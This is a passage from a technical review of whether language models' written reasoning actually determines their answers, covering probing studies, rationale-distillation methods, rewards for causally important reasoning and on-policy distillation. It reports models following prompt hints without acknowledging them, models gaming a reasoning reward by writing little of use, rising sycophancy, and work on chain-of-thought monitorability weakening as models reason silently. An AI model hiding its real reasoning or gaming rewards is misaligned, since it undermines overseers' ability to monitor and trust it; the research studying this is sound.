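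Even when a probe can predict the answer before the explanation begins, the explanation may still affect it. On anachronism questions, the probe predicted the answers almost perfectly, yet changing a few words in the reasoning still changed most of them. The deletion test used only 50 questions per combination, and only ones the model had answered correctly, so it cannot measure how often reasoning corrects a wrong initial answer or replaces a right one with a wrong one.

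Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to look for the same kind of early commitment when a prompt contained a hint. They first removed the responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. Before the model had written anything, their probes predicted with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82 whether it would switch to the hinted option. These early probes were about as good as GPT-5-nano, which read the entire rationale, at distinguishing models that followed the hint from models that would have chosen that option anyway. Probes at the end of the rationale did better than GPT-5-nano.

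The early signal may reflect uncertainty about the question rather than a decision to follow the hint, since models presumably switch more often when they are unsure. In a second experiment, which used examination questions with an expert's hint, a probe on one layer of Qwen3-8B identified the hinted option 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell towards chance (25 per cent) in the middle, then rose to 95 per cent near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint shortly before answering. But in two of the three models, probes could also reliably identify the hinted option when the final answer did not follow it, so a hint can be present in the activations without determining the answer.

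### A decision that becomes readable late

Cox and colleagues found weaker evidence of early answers in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The AUC was much lower than for the other models on every task except anachronisms, and pushing along $w$ changed hardly any more answers than pushing in a random direction. They suggest that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning, though the method was developed for other models and may have failed on this one for technical reasons.

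In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that a model's decision became readable only near the end. Their assistant follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak, for example to correct a mistake. Speaking is the right choice at about 13 per cent of these points. They compared Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, with a version they fine-tuned to give the decision directly.

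| Where they read the decision | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation only, no activations | 0.631 |
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| After 25, 50 and 75 per cent of it | 0.64–0.68 |
| At the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |
| Directly trained version, before its answer | 0.997 |

For most of the reasoning, the activations revealed little more about the decision than the words of the conversation did. As a check, the last row shows that this kind of probe can detect a decision before the model writes any text, if the model has already made one.

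Another probe, which predicted what kind of help the conversation needed, showed the opposite pattern. Its score fell from 0.506 before the reasoning to 0.335 at the end. With five categories, chance is 0.20, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.29. The model may therefore have identified the kind of help needed first and selected its response later.

The flat stretch is better evidence than the jump at the end, because by that point the model may have written that it should speak, and a probe can pick that up from the text. But the flat stretch is based on 196 examples and four positions in the reasoning of one model. There was also a modest early signal in tests on full conversations instead of the short extracts used here.

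Mendi and Bent also intervened on the reasoning. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed more. Much of the effect came from disrupting the model's usual reasoning format. Compared with filler, keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had a modest effect of its own. Without the filler control, a researcher would overestimate how much the decisions depended on the content of the reasoning.

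Early commitment may depend on what a model can do before writing out any reasoning, which would explain the contrast with the yes/no questions. Cox and colleagues' models could judge many everyday actions correctly straight away. Without reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B spoke at 99 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so it had no useful early decision to justify. With reasoning, that figure fell to 23 per cent, but the model then missed 58 per cent of the moments when it should have spoken.

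Training changed this. The directly trained version wrongly spoke at 28 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and missed 8 per cent of the moments when it should have spoken. When Mendi and Bent turned its reasoning back on, these error rates rose to 62 and 24 per cent. Training on the decision alone taught the model to decide at once and made its reasoning less useful. This experiment had no teacher model, but a distilled student that practises answers without rationales could change in the same way.

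### Reasoning that a model does not write down

If early answers depend on what a model can work out silently, they should become more common as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, studies this ability and its causes. One cause is better pretraining, which they measure by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing out the steps, and some changes in architecture also helped.

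Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Distillation involves training on such text, but the finding concerns model-written data in general. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect indicators of how far people can monitor a model through its reasoning, and expects such monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with a greater ability to work without written reasoning.

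Recent releases fit this trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Media reports attribute this partly to a "looped transformer", a design that allows more computation before each written token, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though the model's reasoning remained legible and informative.

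A model that can answer without writing a rationale can still depend on the rationale when it writes one, as the results with misleading rationales showed. But a better-pretrained student may depend less on the same rationales.

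## Training the student to use its explanation

If every training question has only one answer, a student that ignores its rationale can reach the same loss as one that reads it. Several training methods try to prevent this. A useful way to compare them is by whether any question appears in training with two different answers. If one does, a student that ignores the rationale incurs extra loss, at least log 2 per example when both answers are equally common. Otherwise, the loss may encourage the student to read the rationale but does not require it.

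### Less confidence without a rationale

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) splits explaining and answering between two models. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, writes a rationale for each answer option without being given the correct answer. A T5 model with 220 million parameters then reads the question, the options and one of these rationales, and scores the option that the rationale supports. The option with the highest score becomes the answer. Only the T5 model learns from the training questions, so only it can pick up shortcuts from them.

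To discourage shortcuts, they also trained the T5 model on damaged rationales. They either hid the rationale completely or replaced 30 per cent of its tokens with random ones. With an intact rationale, the target probability is 1 for the correct answer $a^*$. With a damaged one and $K$ options, the target is

$$Q'(a) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^*] + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With five options and $\epsilon = 0.5$, for example, the target is 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.1 for each of the others.

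The correct answer is the same in both targets, and only the confidence differs. The T5 model could therefore meet both without following what the rationale says. It could choose its answer from the question alone and set its confidence by whether the rationale is readable.

The table compares PINTO with the same pair of models trained only on intact rationales, and with a T5 model without rationales. QASC is a set of science questions with eight answer options each. The simulator score is how much a simulator's accuracy improves when it reads the rationale.

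| Dataset | Accuracy, no rationales | Accuracy, intact only | Accuracy, PINTO | Simulator score, intact only | Simulator score, PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.7 | 59.5 | 61.7 | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| StrategyQA | 58.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.9 | 56.7 | 58.9 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| QASC | 35.6 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 39.0 |

PINTO also did best when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Wang, Chan and colleagues then tested how much it relied on its rationales. They had GPT-NeoX write rationales for a different, randomly chosen question with the original answer options, and gave these to the T5 model. PINTO's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.6 points, while the version trained on intact rationales lost 0.9 points. PINTO therefore relied more on its rationales, but it still scored about 59.1 per cent with the wrong ones, slightly above the model that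 had never seen a rationale. Some of these rationales may have contained useful facts about the options, but most of PINTO's answers evidently did not depend on having the right explanation.

Hiding the rationale was less useful than the other kind of damage. Used alone, it led to lower simulator scores than no damage on three of the four datasets.

PINTO also takes a lot of compute for a small model, because GPT-NeoX has to write several rationales for every new question. Wang, Chan and colleagues also trained T5 students to write their own rationales, either before or after the answer. On all four datasets, both kinds of student were less accurate than the T5 model without rationales.

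### Training on rationales for wrong answers

SCOTT, the method that Wang and colleagues published a year later, does change the answer. The teacher receives a wrong answer $a'$ as if it were correct and writes a counterfactual rationale $r'$ to support it. The student then learns to give the wrong answer after reading that rationale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_j \log P(a'_j \mid q, r', a'_{<j})$$

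The sum covers only the answer tokens, so this loss does not train the student to write misleading rationales. Wang and colleagues add it to the standard loss, which trains the student to write the correct rationale and then the correct answer.

If that were all, each question would appear with two different answers and nothing but the rationale to distinguish them. But they also add a tag, "Factual" or "Counterfactual", to the start of both the input and the output, so that the student doesn't confuse the two tasks. On a yes/no question, the tag reveals which answer to give:

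| Correct answer | Tag | The rationale supports | The student must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Factual | No | No |
| No | Counterfactual | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Factual | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Counterfactual | No | No |

The last column always matches the third, so a student can succeed by following the rationale. But it can do equally well by working out the correct answer from the question and reversing it whenever the tag is "Counterfactual". A student that answers the strawberry question by word association could do this perfectly without reading the rationale. The log 2 bound does not apply, because the tag supplies the missing bit of information.

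With more than two options, the tag reveals less about the answer. Wang and colleagues choose the wrong answer at random, so on a five-option question a student that ignores the rationale can only guess among four wrong answers, for a loss of at least log 4, or about 1.39, per counterfactual example. This strongly encourages the student to use counterfactual rationales. But it could still use a shortcut whenever the tag is "Factual", which is presumably the tag it is given in normal use.

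With CREAK's true/false claims, the tag and the claim together determine the answer, so the loss permits a student to ignore the rationale. The experiments suggest that the students did not fully exploit this. Adding the counterfactual loss raised their simulator scores and made their accuracy more sensitive to damaged and improved rationales, including on CREAK. A student that relied only on the claim and the tag would not have responded to these edits. One likely reason the students used the rationales is that the teacher tends to end them by stating the answer. Copying that statement works under both tags, and it may be easier to learn than working out the answer and reversing it.

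Copying makes the answer depend on the rationale, but only on its conclusion. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) noticed that rationales for multiple-choice tasks often contained the answer, and that students trained in the standard way learned to copy it. The counterfactual loss also doesn't change how the student writes its rationale. The strawberry student could use "pain" and "enjoy" to decide that its rationale should end in "no", write something about bending, and then copy that "no" as its answer. The shortcut would then determine the rationale's conclusion, and tests that edit the rationale to see whether the answer changes would not detect it.

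Giving the student a rationale for a wrong answer under the "Factual" tag would test the tag more directly. If the student had learned to follow rationales in general, it should give that wrong answer. Removing the tags from training would avoid the problem, but it might make the task more confusing for the student, as Wang and colleagues feared.

### The same idea without a tag

Paul and colleagues propose FRODO, a method that uses two small models. One learns to write rationales by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a worse one. The preferred text is a correct rationale from GPT-3, and the worse one is irrelevant or supports another answer.

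The other model reads the question and a rationale, and gives the answer. Its training combines three losses. Two of them train it to give the correct answer $a^*$ after the correct rationale $r$, and a wrong answer $a'$ after a counterfactual rationale $r'$:

$$-\log P(a^* \mid q, r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log P(a' \mid q, r')$$

Neither contains a tag, so the model cannot tell from the question which answer to give. Here the log 2 bound does apply, and the model is penalized for ignoring the rationale even on yes/no questions.

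The third loss is meant to make the correct answer score higher after the correct rationale than after the counterfactual one. The paper prints it as $\max(0, \Delta + 1)$, where $\Delta$ is the first score minus the second. Minimizing this would make $\Delta$ smaller, the opposite of the stated aim. The intended formula is presumably $\max(0, 1 - \Delta)$, which falls to zero once $\Delta$ reaches 1.

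To test dependence, Paul and colleagues had GPT-4 change each question and write a rationale for the new version. One question was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the changed version asked about Neptune. They then gave the student the original question with the rationale for the changed one, and measured how many points its accuracy fell:

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
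| Standard | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the ranking loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

The counterfactual loss contributed most, as expected from the log 2 argument. But the standard student already responded strongly to the rationale, and the improvement on QuaRel was only 2 points. FRODO also did not make the student follow every rationale. A student that followed every rationale on yes/no questions and scored 80 per cent with the right ones would score 20 per cent if they were all reversed, a fall of 60 points.

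FRODO also improved accuracy. On StrategyQA, it raised a three-billion-parameter T5 from 65.1 to 82.1 per cent, but the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 only from 79.4 to 81.5 per cent. When the models were trained on other datasets and tested on StrategyQA, the gains were 1.8 and 3.0 points.

Another approach changes the question instead of the rationale. Feng and colleagues (2024) use a teacher model in *Teaching Small Language Models Reasoning Through Counterfactual Distillation* to make small edits to a training example so that a different answer becomes correct. An example of an edited question is *Would someone whose back pain has gone enjoy picking strawberries?* Xie and colleagues say the method improves both reasoning and robustness on out-of-domain questions.

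Under this method, each question still has one answer, but two nearly identical questions have different answers. "Pain" and "enjoy" now appear with both "yes" and "no", so the student can no longer predict the answer from those words. It still doesn't need its rationale, because it can read "has gone" in the question and answer directly. Editing questions therefore addresses spurious correlations, while FRODO's counterfactual loss addresses ignoring the rationale, so a student could benefit from either one alone.

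*Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why such edits are efficient. An input edited just enough to change the teacher's answer lies close to the teacher's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get the other. For a simple statistical model, the paper proves that such examples reduce the expected error in the student's parameters. For more complex models, it proves that if a student agrees with the teacher on both the original inputs and their edited versions, its boundary must be close to the teacher's.

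### Separating the rationale from the answer

Dai and colleagues blame shortcuts on learning the rationale and the answer in a single step. Their method, CasCoD, trains the student to write a rationale from the question, and separately to give the answer from the question and the rationale:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log P(r \mid q) \;-\; \alpha \log P(a \mid q, r)$$

They argue that removing the answer from the rationale step lets the student learn to reason without interference from an answer it has already chosen.

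But by the chain rule the standard loss is the sum of the same two terms, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the CasCoD loss is half the standard one. In standard training the answer comes after the rationale, so the student learns to write the rationale without seeing the answer. CasCoD also uses only one answer per question, and a student that ignores its rationale can do as well under its loss as under the standard one.

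Dai and colleagues largely concede this, writing that their method closely mirrors standard distillation apart from adjustable weights and how it handles the delimiters, the fixed phrases that mark where the rationale and the answer begin. They then tested a version that computes both terms in a single pass through the student. The two-step version did better on every dataset, and they conclude that the separation itself is essential.

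Since the terms are the same, the improvement must come from something else in the implementation. The weights are an unlikely cause, because CasCoD beat standard distillation on out-of-domain questions at every tested value of $\alpha$, including 0.9. The delimiters are a more likely cause. A standard student has to write "Therefore, the answer is" before it can answer, and if it fails to do so on unfamiliar questions, it may get no credit for a sensible rationale. CasCoD includes the phrase in the input for the answer step, so its student does not have to write it. Adding the phrase to the standard student's rationales would test this explanation.

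The main comparison adds other methods to the earlier test of Llama 2 students trained on answers alone or on ChatGPT's rationales. The training questions came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks, including arithmetic and symbolic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column averages the simulator scores from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The multi-task student learned answers and rationales separately, using the method of Hsieh and colleagues.

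| Training | In-domain | Out-of-domain, average of four sets | All five sets | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.5 | 47.4 | 48.2 | – |
| Standard distillation | 54.2 | 38.8 | 41.8 | 35.3 |
| SCOTT | 42.4 | 27.9 | 30.8 | 32.8 |
| Multi-task | 42.4 | 43.4 | 43.2 | 3.25 |
| CasCoD ($\alpha = 0.3$) | 59.4 | 47.2 | 49.6 | 36.2 |

On out-of-domain questions, CasCoD scored about 8 points higher than standard distillation, but about the same as the student trained without rationales. It beat that student only on questions like those in training.

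The simulator scores differ little between CasCoD and standard distillation. The two tied with ChatGPT as the simulator, and CasCoD was ahead by 1.8 points with GPT-4. The multi-task student's score of 3.25 is much more informative, because that student writes its answer and rationale separately and the two often fail to match, as Hase and colleagues also found with T5. Simulator scores can therefore detect a rationale that has little to do with the answer, but they are not evidence that CasCoD's student uses its rationale more than the standard student does.

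### Why did SCOTT do so badly?

SCOTT averaged 11 points lower than standard distillation in this comparison, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported comparable accuracy. Xie and colleagues also found a large gap. With Llama 2 as the student, SCOTT scored 31.6 per cent and standard distillation 44.3 per cent; with Mistral, the scores were 37.0 and 53.6 per cent.

These two comparisons are not really independent, because both teams used the same benchmarks and the same version of ChatGPT as the teacher. They may also have tested only part of SCOTT. Contrastive decoding needs the teacher's probability for every token, which is why Wang and colleagues chose an open model as the teacher. ChatGPT did not provide these probabilities in full, and both teams describe their version of SCOTT only as training with extra counterfactual data.

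The tasks also differ, since SCOTT's own tests used questions about common sense and general knowledge. On an arithmetic problem, a rationale for a wrong answer has to contain a false calculation, and training the student to accept false calculations may do more damage.

Paul and colleagues report that SCOTT scored below standard training on two of the datasets it was originally tested on, by 3.6 points on StrategyQA and 7.0 on QASC. They probably took these figures from Wang and colleagues' paper, because they give no SCOTT results for their other two datasets, which that paper did not use. If so, the students had different teachers, GPT-NeoX for SCOTT and the stronger GPT-3 for the others, which could explain the gap.

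All three unfavourable comparisons come from researchers proposing a competing method. They still suggest that SCOTT's accuracy may not hold up on other tasks, but they do not show which part of the method is responsible.

### Does CasCoD remove the preset answer?

Dai and colleagues also compared the two students on their preset-answer test, which checks a student's immediate answer against its answer after reasoning. They wanted the student to escape a wrong preset answer and keep a right one. On a set of 61 other BIG-Bench tasks, the results were:

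| | Standard distillation | CasCoD |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after reasoning, when the preset answer was wrong | 79.7% | 73.3% |
| Right after reasoning, when the preset answer was right | 47.5% | 57.4% |
| Overall accuracy after reasoning | 28.7% | 37.0% |

CasCoD did better on both measures, but any student with higher accuracy probably would. Suppose the preset answer has no influence on the reasoning, and the student is right with probability $p$ in either case. The first measure is then $1-p$ and the second is $p$. Raising accuracy from 28.7 to 37.0 per cent would lower the first and raise the second by 8.3 points each. In fact, the first fell by 6.4 points and the second rose by 9.9.

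A better measure of how closely the two answers are linked is how much more often the student is right after reasoning when its preset answer was right than when it was wrong. The standard student was right 47.5 per cent of the time in the first case and 20.3 per cent in the second, a gap of 27 points. For CasCoD the rates were 57.4 and 26.7 per cent, a gap of 31 points. CasCoD's gap was also larger on the other three out-of-domain sets, by 2, 11 and 14 points. Its reasoned answers were therefore more closely tied to its preset ones. Question difficulty could account for some of this, but one would expect a smaller gap if CasCoD had freed the reasoning from the preset answer.

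### Learning to correct a rationale

CoPeD, the method of Xie and colleagues, also uses wrong rationales, but it never trains the student to give a wrong answer. The teacher supplies a correct and an erroneous rationale for each question, and the student learns two tasks:

- From the question, it writes the correct rationale, then the sentence "the rationale is right", then the answer.
- From the question, the erroneous rationale and the sentence "the rationale is wrong", it writes the correct rationale.

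Each question still has only one answer, so a student can learn the first task while answering from the question alone. It can also learn the second without reading the erroneous rationale, because it has to produce the same correct rationale as in the first task.

CoPeD also does not teach the student to judge its own rationales. In training, the student always writes "the rationale is right" after its own rationale and sees "the rationale is wrong" only in the input. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the student struggles to tell whether its own rationales are correct.

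CoPeD also gives some training examples more weight than others, to reduce the influence of rationales that do not support their answers. If $L_r$ and $L_a$ are the losses on the rationale and the answer, the weight of an example is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|}{\tau}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{2\max(L_r, L_a)}{\tau}\right)$$

The left side is the paper's version, with one term for the total loss and another for the mismatch between rationale and answer. It simplifies to the right side, where only the larger loss affects the weight. With $\tau = 5$, the setting that worked best, an example whose larger loss is 1 gets 2.2 times the weight of one whose larger loss is 3.

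This reduces the weight of examples that are hard for the student, which may well include muddled ones. But it does not distinguish answers that are easy because of the rationale from those that are easy because of a shortcut. If "pain" and "enjoy" make "no" easy to predict, $L_a$ will be low even when the rationale is irrelevant, and the example can keep a high weight.

CoPeD was nevertheless the most accurate method in its own paper's tests with Llama 2, averaging 52.9 per cent over the five sets, against 49.9 for CasCoD and 44.3 for standard distillation. With Mistral, CasCoD was slightly ahead, by 61.6 to 61.2. Language models judged that CoPeD's rationales supported its answers 81.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.2 per cent for standard distillation. These scores measure only whether the rationale and answer agree. Xie and colleagues did not edit the student's rationales to see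 whether its answers changed.

The table compares all six methods by the answers they use in training:

| Method | Does a question appear with two different answers? | What could a student do without following the rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| PINTO | No, only the confidence changes | Answer from the question and check whether the rationale is readable |
| SCOTT | Yes, but a tag marks which is which | On yes/no questions, reverse the answer when the tag changes |
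| FRODO | Yes | At best, get half of the paired examples right |
| Counterfactual distillation | No, but similar questions have different answers | Answer from the details of the question |
| CasCoD | No | Answer from the question |
| CoPeD | No | Answer from the question |

FRODO is the only method whose training loss rules out ignoring the rationale on every paired question. The other methods may still help in practice, as the edits to SCOTT's rationales suggest, but evidence for that has to come from testing the trained student.

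### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

Researchers have recently tried to do the same with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it without using its reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters. They cut the model's reasoning short at every token and compared the probability of its eventual answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. They call the average difference causal importance, and it is zero if the reasoning doesn't change the probability of the answer. Training lowered it on 19 of 40 tasks. They also scored whether another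 model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. On tasks where both scores were low after training, a model trained to answer with no reasoning reached similar accuracy.

One of their remedies is a form of distillation. They chose eight tasks on which the reasoning had almost no effect and had OpenAI's o3-mini write out the steps. They trained the student on those steps without the answers, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and accuracy at about 30 per cent. Adding the training on 64 examples raised causal importance to about 0.4, and larger sets raised accuracy to roughly 50 to 63 per cent. Without the answers, the student gets no practice at going straight from question to answer before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers did not test training on the same steps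 with the answers included, so it is unclear how much leaving them out matters.

Their other remedy is to add causal importance to the reward. This raised causal importance without reducing accuracy, and the reasoning contained more of the steps needed to solve each problem.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, got a much worse result when they used the same reward on Google's Gemma 3 with four billion parameters. Its reasoning shrank to 316 tokens on average, compared with 1,890 under the ordinary reward, and only 30 per cent of its rationales explicitly derived the answer. They suggest that the model learned an easier way to make its answer sensitive to cuts, by writing so little of use that the answer became partly a guess. A reward for changing the answer after someone inserts a mistake had the side effect of making the model explore fewer possibilities and correct itself less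 often, which makes an inserted mistake more likely to survive.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes a related reward, which the model receives if its answer changes when a randomly chosen step is removed. A model might exploit this in a similar way, by making its answers fragile.

To avoid such side effects, Yu, Chen and colleagues shuffle the steps and leave their content unchanged. Let $\ell(s)$ be the average log-probability per token of the model's answer after reasoning $s$, and let $\tilde{s}_1$ and $\tilde{s}_2$ be two shuffled versions. The score is

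$$F = \ell(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(\tilde{s}_1) + \ell(\tilde{s}_2)\right]$$

If shuffling lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is about 0.41. Only attempts with correct answers can receive this reward, and it is largest for those with the highest scores.

The model scored 46.8 per cent on logic problems and games outside its training data, compared with 41.8 per cent when trained with the ordinary reward. When a planted hint changed its answer, it acknowledged the hint 34.0 per cent of the time. The rate was 20.2 per cent for the untrained model and 10.7 per cent for the model trained on the causal importance reward.

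The score would be low for an argument that lists independent facts, because the facts make sense in any order even when the answer depends on them. Another limitation is that the probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the reward measures whether the old model would have relied on the order of the steps. The new model could learn to write steps whose order matters to the old one while still answering by a shortcut. The hint test is some evidence that this did not happen. Yu, Chen and colleagues did not try the method on distilled students, though they suggest using the score to choose among rationales from several teachers.

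### The cost of following a false rationale

A student that follows its rationale will also follow it when the rationale is wrong. Suppose a student ignores its rationales and answers correctly 85 per cent of the time, while its rationales support the correct answer 70 per cent of the time. Training it to always follow them would make it more faithful but lower its accuracy to 70 per cent, until it learned to write better rationales.

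Some of the results fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the student trained on human rationales was slightly more accurate than the others and relied least on its rationales. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, the multi-task student, whose rationale cannot affect its answer, was nearly 5 points more accurate out of domain than the standard student. If rationales get worse on unfamiliar questions, a student trained to follow them should lose the most accuracy, which may partly explain SCOTT's poor scores.

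Following a rationale is also not always desirable. When Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered reasoning on school mathematics problems, it often identified the steps as wrong and then solved the problem correctly. This lowered its score for dependence on the reasoning, although most users would prefer a correct answer to one that followed the wrong steps. Their test on the Poseidon question has the same problem. A student that uses a text about Poseidon and Neptune to conclude that Poseidon is similar to Vulcan gets full marks for following the text, despite failing to detect that the text is about the wrong god.

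When Yu, Chen and colleagues trained a model to depend more on its reasoning, it also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to go along with suggestions in the prompt. Its rate of sycophancy was 21.8 per cent, compared with 10.6 per cent before training and 13.9 per cent with the ordinary reward. It declined less often than before training on three sets of questions that a model should decline to answer. The researchers suggest that a model which relies more on its reasoning may generate an answer in its reasoning when it should refuse, and then repeat that answer in its response.

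The trained model acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed, but it followed so many more that it probably also followed more hints without acknowledging them. If the sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which a hint changed the answer, the untrained model followed a hint without acknowledging it on about 8 per cent of questions (10.6 per cent times the 79.8 per cent of followed hints it left unacknowledged), and the trained model did so on about 14 per cent.

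A student that follows its rationale is easier to correct. Wang and colleagues found that giving their students better rationales improved accuracy most after counterfactual training, so a person who spots a mistake in the explanation has a better chance of fixing the answer. For the same reason, anyone who can insert text into the rationale can make the answer worse.

Training could reduce these problems by using rationales that are possible instead of false. A student that learns to answer "yes" because mushrooms keep best in a hot car is learning to accept nonsense. If the rationale is instead that this particular farm grows its strawberries at shoulder height, the student learns to use information that the question left open. Both rationales give their question a second answer, so a student that ignores the rationale can't get both answers right, but only the mushroom rationale contradicts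 something the student should know. Pairing one question with documents that describe different but possible facts works the same way. When the student makes a mistake in its own reasoning, it should learn to point out the error in writing before giving a different answer, so that the correction becomes part of the explanation.

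## Distilled students that gain accuracy but use evidence less

In standard distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, while in on-policy distillation, the student writes its own response and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Standard distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing whole games and being told only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of your moves.

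If $x$ is the input and $y$ the student's response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's distributions over the next token and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the student's distribution first, this is called reverse KL.

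On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The Qwen team's figures, cited by Thinking Machines Lab, show that it raised a student's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6 per cent. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a core technique for training models after pretraining, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe its spread to self-distillation and interactive agents.

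In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that led the student astray but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. In principle, such scoring could discourage a student from ignoring its rationale. The teacher assigns high probability to whichever answer the preceding argument supports, so a student whose arguments vary gets different target answers for the same question. This works only if the teacher's answers follow from the text. It also doesn't discourage a student from ignoring a supplied document, because the document stays the same every time the question appears.

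### One changed fact

Xu and colleagues tested how on-policy distillation affects a student's use of documents. Their main student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. Their main dataset was QASPER, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. For each test question, they changed one fact in the paper so that the paper supported a different answer. For example, they might change "improves calibration" to "worsens calibration". They updated every mention that depended on the fact, kept the question unchanged and reviewed the pairs by hand before testing any model. The student then wrote a new response to each version.

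Evidence bypass is the share of questions on which the student keeps its original answer after the edit, among those it answered correctly with the original paper. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Evidence bypass | Says so when the evidence is missing | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 69.8 |
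| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's rationales, filtered by answer | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 57.0 |

Every kind of training made the student more accurate on the original papers and less responsive to the edits. On-policy distillation had the largest effect on both, but the standard recipe, in the third row, also raised bypass more than training on answers alone did. Goyal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in instruction tuning.

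Each model's bypass rate is calculated only over the questions it answered correctly, so the two rates cover slightly different questions. As a share of all questions, bypass rose from about 10 per cent (20.1 per cent of the 49.0 per cent answered correctly) to about 19 per cent (35.8 per cent of 52.4 per cent). The 3.4-point gain in accuracy is too small to account for this rise of about 9 points. On PeerQA, a smaller set of questions from peer reviews, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the original papers and fell by 2.6 points on the edited ones.

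Xu and colleagues also tested three other edits. The distilled student kept nearly all of its gain when they reworded the crucial passage without changing its meaning, scoring 51.9 per cent against 48.7 before distillation. It also kept most of the gain when they inserted irrelevant paragraphs from another paper, so not every change to the text erased the gain. When they deleted the evidence, the student should have said that the document was insufficient, but it did so less often than before distillation.

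Bypass also grew with what the student already believed. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the undistilled student preferred the original answer without any document, and divided the questions into quarters:

| Evidence bypass, per cent | Weakest preference | Second quarter | Third quarter | Strongest preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 12 | 16 | 21 | 29 |
| After on-policy distillation | 17 | 24 | 34 | 49 |
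| After training on paired documents | 14 | 19 | 25 | 35 |

A student's prior preference for an answer may come from memory of the published paper rather than from a spurious correlation. Its old answer would then be correct for the real paper and wrong only for the edited one. The student still failed the task, because the prompt told it to use only the document. But Xu and colleagues warn against treating how well a model follows an altered document as a general measure of trustworthiness, since real documents can also be false.

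### What the teacher can see

On-policy distillation does not have to weaken the use of evidence. Xu and colleagues varied one part of the training at a time:

| Change to on-policy distillation | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Evidence bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Teacher told which paragraphs hold the evidence | 57.3 | 47.8 | 22.8 |
| Teacher shown the critical passage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 |
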